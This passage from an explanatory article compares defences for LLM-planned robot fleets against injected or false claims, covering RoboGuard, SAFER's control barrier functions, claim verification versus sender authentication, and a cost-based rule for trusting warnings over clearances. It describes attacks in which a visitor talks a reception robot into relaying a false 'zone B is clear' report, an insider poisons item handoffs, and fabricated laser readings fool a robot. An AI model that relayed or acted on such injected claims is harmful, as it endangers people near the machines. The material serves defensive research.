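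The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, but not on a team. RoboGuard would stop truck 7 if a visitor talked the planner into breaking the rule. But if a false report changed the map to show no people in zone B, the protected model would write no constraint. RoboGuard checks whether a plan is safe given the robot's information, while the CPV Gate checks whether there is good reason to accept that information.

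*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* presents a system called SAFER, which its developers tried on hardware with several robots and a person. SAFER gives the planner safety feedback at several stages and also uses control barrier functions. These are mathematical limits on a robot's movement that keep it within a safe region. A simple example uses the distance *d* to the nearest person and a minimum safe distance *d*(min):

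*h* = *d* − *d*(min)

The controller allows only movements that keep *h* at or above zero, so the truck must slow down as it gets closer to someone and stop before *h* becomes negative. If the truck measures *d* with its own sensors, a false message about zone B does not affect the calculation.

SAFER's developers report that it had fewer safety violations than other planners while staying efficient. They tested it on unsafe plans, not false claims from a teammate, so the results are only indirect evidence about injection. A distance limit could stop the truck from hitting a person it detects, but it would not prevent a camera from recording in a private hospital room.

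### Whether to trust the sender or check the claim

Huang and colleagues conclude that a sender's identity is not a reliable reason to believe a message, because both of their attackers worked through genuine robots. They propose that each claim should include its type, source, supporting evidence, scope and age, and whether anyone authorised it. The table shows how this could look for two messages about zone B.

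| Field | Reception robot's message | Inspection robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | Repeated remark | Direct observation |
| Original source | Visitor | Inspection robot 3 |
| Evidence | None | Laser scan of the whole zone |
| Authorisation | None | Assigned to inspect zone B |
| Covers | Zone B | Zone B |
| Time | 14:02 | 14:02 |

A simple program could reject the reception robot's message without interpreting any English. It could also reject the inspection robot's message at 15:00, because people may have walked into the zone by then.

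Robots that check claims still need to check senders. Truck 7 can rely on the laser scan only if it knows that inspection robot 3 produced it, which requires a signature. An order such as "Take the pallet to bay 4" is neither true nor false, so the truck needs to know whether the sender had the authority to give it. Checking a sender is also fast and gives the same answer every time, whereas the models that judged agent cards disagreed widely. For a small fleet with no robots that talk to the public, good authentication and narrow permissions may remove most of the risk at a much lower cost.

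Huang and colleagues have the stronger argument for a fleet with an entry robot, because a signature doesn't show whether a claim came from what the robot saw or from what a visitor told it. Their proposal still has three practical problems.

The evidence needed to check a claim may not exist. Zone B may have no sensor, and a supervisor's spoken approval leaves nothing for a robot to inspect. In the insider's attack on the item handoff, the gate labelled all 63 claims unverified. An operator must then choose between stopping work and letting the robots act on unsupported claims. Recording approvals in a signed log would help, but staff would have to use it every time.

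Sensors can also be wrong, and attackers can fool them. Dorzhiev's simulated robot reacted to fabricated laser readings in every run. A second sensor helps most if the same trick doesn't work on both. If an attacker can fool a camera and a laser scanner one time in 20 each, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 400. But two cameras looking at the same misleading sign may fail together nearly every time one of them does.

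The remaining difficulty is time. Prakash's test with several agents took about 2.7 seconds, nearly all of it for the models and other software rather than the tokens. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 4 metres while a similar group of models checked a warning. That could be too late if the warning was that someone had fallen in the aisle.

Robots can avoid most of this delay by treating warnings and clearances differently. Let *p* be the probability that a message is true, and suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping or waiting for no reason. If the message is "stop, there is a person ahead", the truck should obey whenever:

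1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 0.1%

If the message is "zone B is clear", the truck should enter only when:

*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* > 99.9%

With these numbers, an unverified warning is almost always enough to stop the truck, but an unverified clearance is almost never enough to send it in. The gate could therefore let warnings through at once and check them afterwards.

An attacker could exploit this rule to halt a warehouse with false warnings. The operator could limit the damage by asking a person to step in after a sender's second or third false alarm. Stopping is also unsafe for some machines. A drone cannot switch off its motors in the air, and a truck that halts in front of a fire exit creates a new danger. Each type of robot therefore needs its own safe response to a warning it has not had time to check.
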